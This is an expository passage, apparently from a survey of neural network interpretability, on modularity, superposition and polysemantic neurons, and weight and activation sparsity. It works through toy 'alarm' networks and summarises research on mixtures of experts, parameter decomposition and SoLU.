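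A densely wired network can still be explained part by part. Bechtel's example is the macaque visual system, which has about a third of all possible connections between its 32 regions, yet different regions process colour, shape and movement. Decomposition only requires the parts to be independent enough for someone to say what each contributes. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that some explanations in neuroscience deal with systems whose parts lack even that much independence, and that the concept of mechanistic explanation must either be broadened to include these explanations or allow exceptions.

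A system can also have parts that don't match the tasks we expected. A steam engine's speed can be kept steady by a centrifugal governor, whose spinning arms rise and close a valve as the engine speeds up. A computer program for the same purpose would probably measure the speed, compare it with a target and calculate a correction, but no part of the governor does the comparing. Similarly, someone searching a network for the steps of a textbook algorithm could miss its real modules.

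### Separation in the wiring and separation in the work

*Structural* modularity concerns the connections. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, treats each neuron as a point and each connection as a line whose weight is the absolute value of the network's weight. For a division of the neurons into groups X₁ to Xₖ, the normalized cut is

n-cut = W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + Wₖ/Vₖ

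Here Wᵢ is the total weight of the lines leaving group i, and Vᵢ is the sum of the weights of all the lines at each of the group's neurons, so a line inside the group counts twice. Dividing the n-cut by k gives, roughly, the share of a typical group's connection weight that leads outside it. A low value means the groups are well separated.

*Functional* modularity concerns what the groups do. Researchers usually test it by deleting a group, which means setting its activations to zero. If deleting one group harms task A but not task B, and deleting another does the reverse, the result is called a double dissociation. This is good evidence of a division of labour, but not of completely separate pathways, because single, highly interconnected networks have also produced double dissociations, as Bechtel notes.

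A small change to the alarm network shows how far apart the two ideas can be. Replace the single alarm with two lamps. Lamp 1 displays h1 (sensors 1 and 2), and lamp 2 displays h2 (sensors 3 and 4). No connection joins the two halves, so the n-cut is 0. Now insert a layer that mixes the two signals, and let the lamps undo the mixing:

z1 = h1 + h2

z2 = h1 − h2

lamp 1 = (z1 + z2) / 2

lamp 2 = (z1 − z2) / 2

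Substituting the first two lines into the last two gives lamp 1 = h1 and lamp 2 = h2, so the function is unchanged. (These sums have no ReLU, but the trick would also work with one. Adding 1 to z2 keeps it from going negative, and the lamps can correct for the extra 1.) But the wiring is now tangled. The lowest n-cut of any two-way split is about 0.48, and that split leaves both lamps on the same side.

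Deleting neurons gives an equally discouraging result. The last column of this table shows a different operation, which removes only h1's contribution and changes z1 and z2 by the same magnitude.

| h1, h2 | Lamps in the intact network | After deleting z1 | After deleting h1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | ½, −½ | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | −½, ½ | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

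Deleting z1 damages both lamps. Deleting h1's contribution turns lamp 1 off but doesn't affect lamp 2, so the network still has two functional modules, though they lie along directions that combine the neurons z1 and z2. Other measures of function can miss this mixing. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for example, calculates functional modularity from correlations between neurons' activities. If the sensors behave like independent coin tosses, z1 and z2 are uncorrelated, just as h1 and h2 are.

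Something similar happens in trained networks. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back in at each time step, after training them on 11 tasks from cognitive science. They tried to separate two of the tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks used softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, and others used tanh, which squeezes every value to between −1 and 1. The researchers scored each attempt by how strongly it produced a double dissociation:

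| What they deleted | Softplus networks | tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Groups of directions, after a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Groups of directions, after a more general linear change | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The activation function is part of the architecture, so a design choice affected whether the modules in these networks lined up with neurons. A function that gives neurons this special status creates a privileged basis. The tanh networks also had modules, but anyone examining them neuron by neuron would have concluded that they didn't. However, Saha and colleagues had to specify the two tasks before they could search for the directions that separated them, and a person trying to understand an unfamiliar network doesn't have a list of its tasks. They also report that language models keep syntax and meaning in separate directions, but they judged this by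 which sentences ended up close together, which is weaker evidence about computation than deletion is.

Conversely, parts of a network can be wired separately without doing separate work. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) joined two dense sub-networks of 100 neurons each and gave each one its own handwritten digit. The combined network had to return one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half could recognize its own digit and send the other half a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd. The task fits Simon's theory well because each half needs only this one-bit summary of the other.

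Béna and Goodman varied the fraction of possible connections between the halves and measured specialization in three ways. On two of the measures, the halves began to specialize only when fewer than 1% of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction were present. On the third, specialization began to rise at higher fractions but stayed modest until the fraction fell to about 11%. With about 18% of the connections present, the halves could still show almost no specialization, even though a standard index of structural modularity was 0.35 out of a possible 0.5, which many people would consider high. The networks used their freedom to send much more than the one necessary bit.

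### What pushes training towards modules

Training rewards correct outputs, and the mixed and unmixed lamp networks have identical outputs. A network can mix two signals and undo the mixing later in infinitely many ways, but only a few arrangements keep the signals apart, so a modular result would be a coincidence unless something else favored modularity.

Weight decay, the most common extra pressure, does not favor the unmixed network in this example. It penalizes the sum of the squared weights. If the mixing and unmixing layers share the scaling evenly, their eight weights are each about 0.71 in size, and the squares add up to 4. An unmixed network that passes h1 and h2 along needs four weights of 1, whose squares also add up to 4. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights does favor the unmixed network, because the sizes add up to 4 there and to 5.7 in the mixed network. A penalty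 on each connection also favors it, because it has four connections and the mixed network has eight.

Biologists had already proposed that pressure to limit wiring produces modules. Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson, in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), evolved small simulated networks to recognize patterns on the left and right sides of an artificial retina. The networks became modular when selection favored less wiring as well as performance, but not when it favored performance alone. Some connections between modules may still be worth keeping. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026), the networks evolved enough separation to support distinct roles without breaking into disconnected pieces.

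Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found another pressure towards modularity in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005). They evolved logic circuits towards a goal that kept switching between combinations of the same sub-problems, and modular circuits emerged. Suppose the alarm's rule alternates between "either pair" and "both pairs". A network that computes h1 and h2 separately only has to change its last step at each switch, while a tangled one may have to change everywhere. Ordinary training doesn't supply this pressure, because its goal stays the same.

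In *Seeing Is Believing* (2023), Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and penalises each connection by its weight multiplied by its length. Training also swaps neurons' positions from time to time, since gradual changes to the weights cannot move a neuron that started in the wrong place. When a small network had to compute unrelated formulas, it split into parts that were visible when the network was drawn. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that noise which grows with the signal, or an equivalent penalty, also led ordinary networks to modular solutions of modular problems. With little training data, these networks did far better on unfamiliar inputs than fully connected ones did.

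All these experiments used small networks, and most used problems whose parts the researchers already knew. Nobody knows what the parts of English are, or whether it has any that separate this cleanly.

### How modular ordinary networks are

Filan measured networks that nobody had designed to be modular. To test whether a trained network's n-cut was unusually low, he compared it with copies in which he had shuffled the weights within each layer. In one experiment, he trained ten digit classifiers with dropout, which randomly silences neurons during training, and pruned away 90% of their weights. All ten were more clusterable than all of their 320 shuffled copies. Several well-known image classifiers trained by other researchers were also more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies.

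The difference was reliable but small. When the digit classifiers were divided into ten clusters, about 67% of a typical cluster's connection weight led outside it, compared with 74% in the shuffled copies. With that much weight running between clusters, the classifiers were not nearly decomposable, and a single summary value for each cluster would not describe them.

Filan also investigated where the clusters came from. Networks that trained on random labels but failed to learn them were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, while networks that memorized a smaller random dataset were. So the updates produced clusters only when the network learned something. Another test used a task with two obvious parts, in which the network saw two digits side by side and reported the last digit of their sum. Compared with a task in which the two digits always matched, this did not lower the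 n-cut and only widened the gap between trained and shuffled networks. Penalties on weight size had irregular effects, which is evidence against any simple version of the wiring-cost theory.

The clusters had some functional meaning. Removing one was more likely than chance to cause an unusually large drop in accuracy, and its neurons were easier to activate together than random groups of neurons were. But the clusters did not specialize in particular classes of image. The n-cut is also a flawed measure, because multiplying all the weights into a neuron by ten and dividing all the weights out of it by ten changes the n-cut of a ReLU network without changing any output. When Filan trained networks to have a low n-cut, he had to rescale the weights after every step to prevent training from lowering the n-cut this way.

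Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided a network's neurons into arbitrary clusters before training and rewarded the network for keeping its weights inside them. They measured the fraction of the squared weights that lay inside clusters. In an image classifier trained without this reward and split into two clusters, the fraction was 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. With the reward, a small transformer learned modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) perfectly with no connections between clusters.

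In the second version of their paper, the researchers reported that the clusters specialized. They turned off the clusters in an image classifier one at a time, then all but one, and found that one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. In the third version, they wrote that the clusters are not obviously specialized and that the expected benefits for interpretability did not appear. They still found smaller circuits in clustered networks. When they removed every connection that the network could do without for each class of image, the circuits left in an ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters than those in a clustered one. Part of this difference may be automatic, because the training had already pushed the weights between clusters towards zero.

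*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about training for clusterability, which in its experiments reduced accuracy and failed to give the modules meaningful roles. Making groups of neurons compete for inputs worked better. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and each group's activity came to depend on the class of the input. This makes sense because a penalty on connections between clusters doesn't specify what each cluster should contain, whereas under competition, a group that is already slightly better at trucks gets more trucks to learn from.

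### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts also use competition for inputs. Bechtel describes an early example from 1991, in which Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and Andrew Barto had three small networks compete while a gating network selected which one responded. The task was either to identify a letter or to locate it. During training, one network learned to locate letters and another learned to identify them, although nobody had assigned them these tasks.

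In a modern mixture-of-experts language model, each expert is an MLP, and a layer may contain from a handful to hundreds of them. A router uses a token's vector to score the experts, then sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Their outputs go into the residual stream. This architecture guarantees a kind of structural modularity, because experts in the same layer never take each other's neurons as input, and someone analyzing the model can ignore the experts that the router did not select for a token. Experts in different layers can still interact through the residual stream.

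The evidence so far is mixed on whether experts specialize in anything a person could name. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reports no obvious pattern by topic in Mistral's Mixtral, which has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The router's choices were similar for biology and philosophy papers, and depended more on syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. *ST-MoE* (2022), by Barret Zoph and colleagues, did find some experts that could be labeled, including ones for punctuation and proper names. These labels describe which tokens an expert receives, but not what it does to them.

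There are two reasons to expect this. Developers usually add a penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the experts so that all of them are used, and an even spread need not match categories that people would recognize. Also, when a model has eight experts and covers thousands of subjects, each expert must handle many unrelated ones. One response is to use far more experts. Golechha and colleagues cite MONET, a 2024 design that aims for monosemantic experts and has 262,144 of them in each layer. This may make each expert easier to name, but it leaves a reader with about a quarter of a million names per layer. Another response is gradient routing, in which developers decide beforehand what each module will learn and block the training updates that would teach it anything else. They can then remove an ability by removing its module. Like a concept bottleneck, this works only for abilities that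 developers listed in advance.

### Looking for modules in the weights

If the modules in an ordinary network don't coincide with its neurons, heads or layers, researchers can try to find them after training. *Parameter decomposition* looks for them in the weights themselves. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes the network's weights as a sum:

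weights = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

Each P represents one candidate mechanism and is a full set of weights for the network, though most of those weights may be zero. The method looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. Unlike the search for directions that separate two tasks, this method doesn't need a list of tasks in advance.

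The mixed lamp network shows how this can succeed where deleting neurons failed. The mixing layer has four weights, and there are two natural ways to split them. One is by neuron, with the weights into z1 in one component and those into z2 in the other. The other is by signal, so that one component carries h1 into both neurons and the other carries h2. Both splits add up to the original weights, and their components are equally simple. They differ in how many components each input needs:

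| Inputs, out of 16 | Components needed, split by neuron | Components needed, split by signal |
|---|---|---|
| Neither pair on (9) | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly one pair on (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Both pairs on (1) | 1 | 2 |
| Total over all 16 inputs | 13 | 8 |

The split by signal is the best one, and it gives the modules a person would want. Removing the component that carries h2 turns off lamp 2 and leaves lamp 1 unchanged.

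Real networks have too many possible splits to compare in a table, so the method searches by gradient descent. Braun and colleagues tested it on toy networks with known mechanisms. It mostly recovered them, but it took a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey made it more robust in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). Their version breaks the weights into very small pieces and learns to predict which pieces matter for each input. It then removes the others by random amounts to check that the output stays the same.

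The result depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If the two pairs of sensors always switched on together, the split by neuron would need one component each time and the split by signal would need two, so the method would select the split by neuron. That may be the right answer, since two signals that always occur together do not need separate explanations. But the modules could then change when the network receives new inputs, and an explanation based on the old modules would no longer show which parts a reader can safely ignore.

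## Superposition: why one neuron often stands for several things

In the mixed lamp network, each neuron carried a blend of two signals, and a reader could separate them only by looking along the right directions. Neurons in trained networks often carry blends too, some of them odd. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two neurons that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responded to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. If the network has a separate direction for each of these things, a reader only needs to find the directions, but the task is harder if the network has more features than neurons. The architecture influences which of these happens, though less than one might expect.

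### When a neuron is a natural unit

The outputs of two neurons give a point on a plane, with one axis per neuron. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees describes the same point with two different numbers. If the next step only multiplies these numbers by weights and adds the results, the choice of axes makes no difference, because the next weights can undo the rotation. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a space as having a non-privileged basis and gives the residual stream of a transformer as an example. There is no reason to expect a single number in that stream, such as the fortieth, to have a meaning of its own.

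ReLU removes this freedom to rotate the axes because it acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons have totals of 1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 1 and 0. If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates 0 and 1.41. ReLU changes neither, so rotating the axes back gives 1 and −1 again. The rotated network computes something different, so the neurons' own axes are special, and the layer is said to have a privileged basis. Barez and colleagues locate the privileged basis of a transformer in the hidden layers of its MLPs, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately.

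A privileged basis encourages features to line up with neurons, but training can undo this effect. If every neuron stays above zero, ReLU does nothing and the layer is effectively linear. This happened in one of the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, where training kept all the hidden neurons positive when they had biases.

### The rotation test

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual neurons in image classifiers were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. If that were true in general, there would be no reason to study neurons individually. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim directly.

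They assembled images with labelled regions for 1,197 concepts, such as lamps, grass or the colour red. For each unit (the image-network equivalent of a neuron), they marked the regions where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then divided the area where these regions overlapped a concept's labelled regions by the total area the two covered. If this score was above 0.04, they counted the unit as a detector for that concept. They measured a layer's interpretability by the number of different concepts its units detected.

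The main experiment used the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained here to recognise places. Randomly rotating the layer's representation reduced the number of concepts with a detector unit by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The later layers could undo any rotation exactly, so the network's accuracy would not change. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, reports a significant drop for a second network.

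Because the rotation changes only the axes, this is good evidence that the units in these networks had a special status. It doesn't establish that the activation function gave them that status, since both networks had one. Bau and colleagues also found that batch normalisation could weaken that status. This operation rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of training examples. Adding it to AlexNet raised accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but seemed to reduce the number of detectors significantly. They suspected that the rescaling made it easier for training to rotate the axes.

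Bau and colleagues also ranked four architectures by the number of detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet came first, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and they suggested that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability. The ranking is much weaker evidence than the rotation test, because these networks differ in many ways besides depth, including width. When they tripled AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it, many more detectors appeared, although accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

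A more basic limitation is that the method counts each unit only under the concept it matches best, even if it passes the threshold for several. A neuron for lipstick and wild boars would therefore add as much to the count as a neuron for lipstick alone, if its best score stayed above 0.04. The test measures whether neurons match concepts better than other directions do, but it gives little information about how many other things they respond to.

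### Why rare features can share space

If a network's features were only rotated, there would be at most one per neuron and the right rotation would separate them all. Superposition is the storing of more features than there are neurons, as overlapping directions, and no rotation can undo it. Elhage and colleagues built a toy network to find out when it happens:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The input x is a list of feature values. Each feature is 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The matrix W compresses x into a shorter vector h, and its columns are the features' directions. The model then uses the same directions to read the features back out of h, adds a bias b and applies ReLU to produce x′. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x, with more weight on the more important features. The entries of WᵀW measure how much the directions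 overlap, and hence how much each feature interferes with reading the others.

Without the final ReLU, the network stored only the most important features, one for each dimension of h. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were often present, but stored more features than h had dimensions when features were rare.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain why with two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and is 1 with probability p, independently of the other. One option is to store the first and give up on the second. Another is to point them in opposite directions, so that h = x1 − x2. Then ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present and cancel out. The average squared errors are p for the first option and 2p² for the second:

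| Probability of each feature | Error if one is dropped | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |

Dropping a feature causes an error every time it occurs, while letting two features share a neuron causes errors only when both occur together, which seldom happens if they are rare. This advantage depends on ReLU, because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

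Three features fit into two dimensions in much the same way. The toy networks sometimes arranged them as a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w1 = (1, 0)

w2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

w3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

To find the overlap between two directions, one multiplies their first numbers, multiplies their second numbers, and adds the results. For w1 and w2 this gives −0.5, and the other two pairs give the same. A feature therefore contributes its full value to its own reading and −0.5 times its value to each of the others. With b set to 0 and every active feature equal to 1, the network works like this:

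| Features present | h | Readings before ReLU | x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

One feature alone comes through perfectly, because ReLU turns the negative interference into zero. Two active together each come through at half strength, and three cancel out, so no later layer could tell them apart from an empty input.

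The first number in h responds to all three features. Rotating the axes wouldn't give each feature its own number, because a plane has only two perpendicular directions. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which stays the same under rotation. By this definition, two perpendicular features that both neurons respond to are not in superposition, even though the neurons are polysemantic. The definition also requires that the network be able to recover the features to a stated accuracy.

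The frequency at which sharing becomes worthwhile depends on the details of the model. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) studies a toy model with a different loss and treats each dimension as capacity that features divide among themselves. In the triangle, each feature gets two-thirds of a dimension. According to Shi and colleagues, sharing becomes optimal for some features in that model once the average of their fourth powers exceeds three times the square of their average square. A feature that is usually 0 and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 meets this condition if it is nonzero less than a third of the time. In both models, the main cause of sharing is how rarely features occur in the data.

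### From directions to neurons

The vector h in this toy model has no privileged basis, so it is more like the residual stream than an MLP. Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. When each feature was present at least half the time, every neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. These results come from the best of 1,000 training runs, and a typical run was often similar but less tidy.

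In the next experiment, 40 neurons computed the absolute value of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, which would cover only 20 features. When features were common, the network used each neuron for one feature, and when they were very rare, every neuron became highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels of rarity, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. People's preference for simple explanations would lead them to expect a clean detector, and they would appear to find one if they looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most strongly.

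Building wider layers may not reduce superposition. In the toy model, doubling the number of dimensions only doubled the number of features that the network stored, as long as many more were available. If language has a nearly unlimited supply of useful features, a wider network will store more of them with just as much superposition.

### Polysemantic neurons by accident

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) shows that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature to have its own, so a shortage of neurons is not the only possible cause.

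Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to some neurons than to others. The researchers added a penalty on activations that takes the same amount off every connection, while the benefit of representing the feature strengthens each connection in proportion to its size. The strongest connection therefore grows and the others shrink to zero. If the same neuron starts with the strongest connection for both dogs and aeroplanes, it can end up representing both. When the two weights have opposite signs, ReLU at the output keeps the features apart, as in the two-feature example, and training does not push them onto separate neurons.

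The expected number of neurons that become polysemantic by accident is easy to estimate. With m neurons, two features have a 1 in m chance of starting out strongest on the same one, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, which gives roughly n²/4m polysemantic neurons. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in a network with 4,096. Experiments over this range fitted the formula well.

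Under the accidental theory, doubling a layer's width halves the number of polysemantic neurons, which is not what the other theory predicts. The starting weights also matter under the accidental theory. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) offers some support for both points. Networks with more neurons had more monosemantic ones, and in the largest networks their number seemed to keep rising after the loss had stopped improving. Starting the neurons with a negative bias made them more monosemantic without increasing the loss, even when there were fewer neurons than features. At least some of the polysemanticity in those networks was therefore avoidable. The paper still leans towards the view that neurons become polysemantic because a network has too few of them.

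The accidental theory is weakened by its training data, which never contained two features at once, so features could share a neuron without interfering. If dogs and aeroplanes sometimes appeared together, their signals would partly cancel, and training would tend to move one of them. Most pairs of unrelated things rarely appear together, though, so this pressure might be slight. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to overlap features that never occur together. The lipstick and wild boar neuron fits that finding, but two things picked at random would usually fit just as well, so the example can't settle the matter.

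Some neurons may only look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron in a language model activates for several concepts, the inputs may all share a word. For example, a neuron that activates on "bank" in articles about money and articles about rivers may be responding to the word rather than to two concepts. Measures of polysemanticity that ignore this will count too many features per neuron.

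Superposition in large language models remains unproven, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but these have other possible causes. Researchers have also extracted millions of readable directions from language models using sparse autoencoders, which re-express a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. But Barez and colleagues warn that methods of this kind can find readable directions even without superposition.

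Shi and colleagues report an argument by Liu et al. (2025) that, under heavy superposition, a network's loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is its width, because the squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m. Openly available language models had a fitted exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted value of 1. This is encouraging for the theory, but other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, and the accompanying measurements of overlap cover only the last step, which scores possible next tokens.

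### Computing with shared neurons

Elhage and colleagues speculated that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. Later theory limits how large the simulated network can be, because storing features takes far fewer neurons than computing new ones.

Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Adler and Shavit (2024) about networks that compute ANDs of pairs of inputs, much as h1 does in the alarm. If only a few features are present at once, the number of dimensions needed to *store* them grows with the logarithm of the number of features, which is about 20 for a million features. The number of neurons a fixed-depth network needs to be able to *compute* any chosen list of ANDs grows with the square root of the product of the list's length and its logarithm, which is about 4,500 for a million ANDs. Both figures leave out constant factors, so only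 the gap between them means much. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) treats such bounds as limits that any method of interpretation must respect. Shi and colleagues are rightly more careful, because the bound is for an architecture that can compute every such list, and a network that has to compute only one particular list might need fewer neurons.

Even so, 4,500 neurons for a million ANDs would allow a lot of sharing. Hänni et al. (2024) show how this could work. Their neurons are like the ones in the alarm, except that each connects to a random set of sensors instead of a pair, and responds when any two of them are on. To find out whether sensors 1 and 2 are both on, one can average the outputs of all the neurons that connect to both. Other pairs will set off a few of these neurons, but if few sensors are on at once, the average stays close to the right answer. No neuron in this network stands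 for a particular AND, but someone who knows the wiring can work out every AND from the neurons' outputs. The guarantee that this works requires an enormously wide network. For a million inputs, the part of the width formula that depends on the number of inputs is already about 25 billion.

Researchers have disagreed about whether training produces anything similar, and Shi and colleagues trace the argument through three papers. Braun et al. (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat et al. (2026) found that the set-up also mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed this mixing.

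Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the unmixed task with different losses. With squared errors, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors much more heavily, it handled all 100 features imperfectly. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To check that these groups of neurons really encoded the features, they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons. The strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

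Barez and colleagues correctly describe superposition as a consequence of architectures that permit it, but these two networks had the same architecture and only one of them shared its neurons. The difference came from the loss in this experiment, and from how rare the features were in the earlier toy models. An architecture can prevent sharing or penalize it, but one that permits sharing doesn't determine whether it happens.

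### Operations that help or hinder reading the weights

Changing the activation function can make features less likely to share neurons. In 2022 Elhage and other researchers at Anthropic proposed SoLU, the softmax linear unit, which multiplies each neuron's total by e raised to that total, divided by the sum of the same exponential over all neurons in the layer. Large totals pass through almost unchanged, and small ones shrink. A feature that activates one neuron strongly therefore shrinks less than one that activates several neurons weakly, which should push features towards single neurons.

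SoLU did raise the share of neurons that people could interpret. But the design also included layer normalisation, which let the other features back in. Layer normalisation subtracts the average from a vector and divides the result by its standard deviation. A layer of eight neurons shows the problem. Here the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squares:

| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
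|---|---|---|
| Totals | 4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Length before SoLU | 4 | 4 |
| Length after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Length after layer normalisation | 2.8 | 2.8 |

SoLU makes the spread-out feature about a quarter as strong as the other one. Layer normalisation then rescales both to the same length, so a network can still use the spread-out feature at full strength.

Comparing activation functions is a much narrower test than comparing ResNet with AlexNet, so SoLU is better evidence that a design choice can change how well features line up with neurons. It is poor evidence that the network had less superposition, because the features that no longer fitted the readable neurons could persist as faint patterns across many neurons, where a person checking one neuron at a time would miss them. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that many attempts to encourage readable activations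 have allowed "superposition to sneak through" and have also reduced performance. Training for sparse activations or sparse weights is a more forceful way to pursue the same aim.

Layer normalisation also makes it harder to read the residual stream as a sum. Suppose one attention head adds 2 in the direction for "this text is French". If the standard deviation of the whole vector is 4, the next layer receives 0.5. If an unrelated component raises the standard deviation to 8, the next layer receives 0.25, even though the head's output is the same. Barez and colleagues note that, for any one input, researchers can fold most of the operation into the neighbouring weights and treat the rest as a single scaling factor. But that factor changes with the input, so the weights alone don't determine how much a contribution matters.

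Researchers have since found that a trained model can work without layer normalisation. Sharkey and colleagues cite Stefan Heimersheim's 2024 work on removing it, and by 2025 researchers had removed it from trained GPT-2 models. Once the scaling no longer varies with the input, each component's contribution to the final scores is a fixed function of what it adds to the stream. So what the models had learned did not depend on this obstacle to interpretation. But removing it gives no reason to expect more readable neurons, because the model still has to represent as many features with the same number of neurons.

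Bilinear layers go further and remove the threshold. Each neuron in a bilinear layer computes two weighted sums of its inputs and multiplies them together. The alarm's first neuron could be x1 × x2, which gives the same answers as relu(x1 + x2 − 1) when sensors read 0 or 1. The whole alarm becomes

alarm = x1x2 + x3x4

Every output of a bilinear layer is a sum like this one, in which each pair of inputs has its own coefficient. Anyone can calculate the coefficients from the weights without running the network. Inputs interact only two at a time, well within the limit of four variables that people can relate. In a ReLU layer, by contrast, the effect of one input can depend on whether all the others together have pushed the neuron past its threshold.

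There are a great many pairs, however. A layer that reads a vector of 768 numbers, the width of the smallest GPT-2, has 295,296 coefficients for each output. Linear algebra can condense such a table into a list of directions, each with a strength, so that the output is a weighted sum of squares. For the alarm, one such list is

alarm = ¼(x1 + x2)² − ¼(x1 − x2)² + ¼(x3 + x4)² − ¼(x3 − x4)²

This version keeps the two pairs of sensors apart. But the first and third terms have the same strength, and one can replace them with two others without changing the sum:

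⅛(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4)² + ⅛(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)²

Now both directions involve all four sensors. The two versions are equally exact, and nothing in the weights favors the one a person would find easier to read. This ambiguity disappears when the strengths differ, but the directions must still be perpendicular, and features in superposition are not perpendicular to each other.

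## Sparsity: training networks with few active weights or neurons

Both ways of writing the bilinear alarm as a sum of squares are exact, but the more readable one, which keeps the pairs of sensors apart, has eight nonzero weights inside its brackets, while the one that mixes all four sensors has twelve. A training rule that keeps the number of nonzero weights small would therefore favour the readable version. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried such rules on language models, along with rules that limit how many neurons can be active at once.

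### Few connections and few active neurons

A network has sparse weights if most of its possible connections are zero, whatever the input. It has sparse activations if only a few neurons are active on any one input, though which ones may vary. A network can have both. For example, an alarm might have forty sensors in twenty pairs, and twenty neurons that each read one pair and activate only when both sensors are on. Only 40 of the 800 possible weights are then nonzero. If each sensor is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, each neuron is active 1% of the time, and usually no neuron is active.

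The parity network has sparse activations without sparse weights. When one sensor is on, only one of the network's four neurons is active, but that neuron is connected to every sensor. Conversely, a neuron that computes relu(1 − x1) is connected to only one sensor and is active whenever that sensor is off.

Sparse weights make a neuron easier to understand, because fewer inputs can interact there and people can relate only about four variables at once. A decision is easier to explain when activations are sparse, because neurons at zero contribute nothing to it. In a short note, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao of OpenAI adds that the ultimate goal is for most features to have no connection to most other features. Sparse weights guarantee this if the features are the neurons and the residual channels (the individual numbers in the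 residual stream). Gao considers this the most straightforward guarantee, but says it comes at a "terrible cost" in training.
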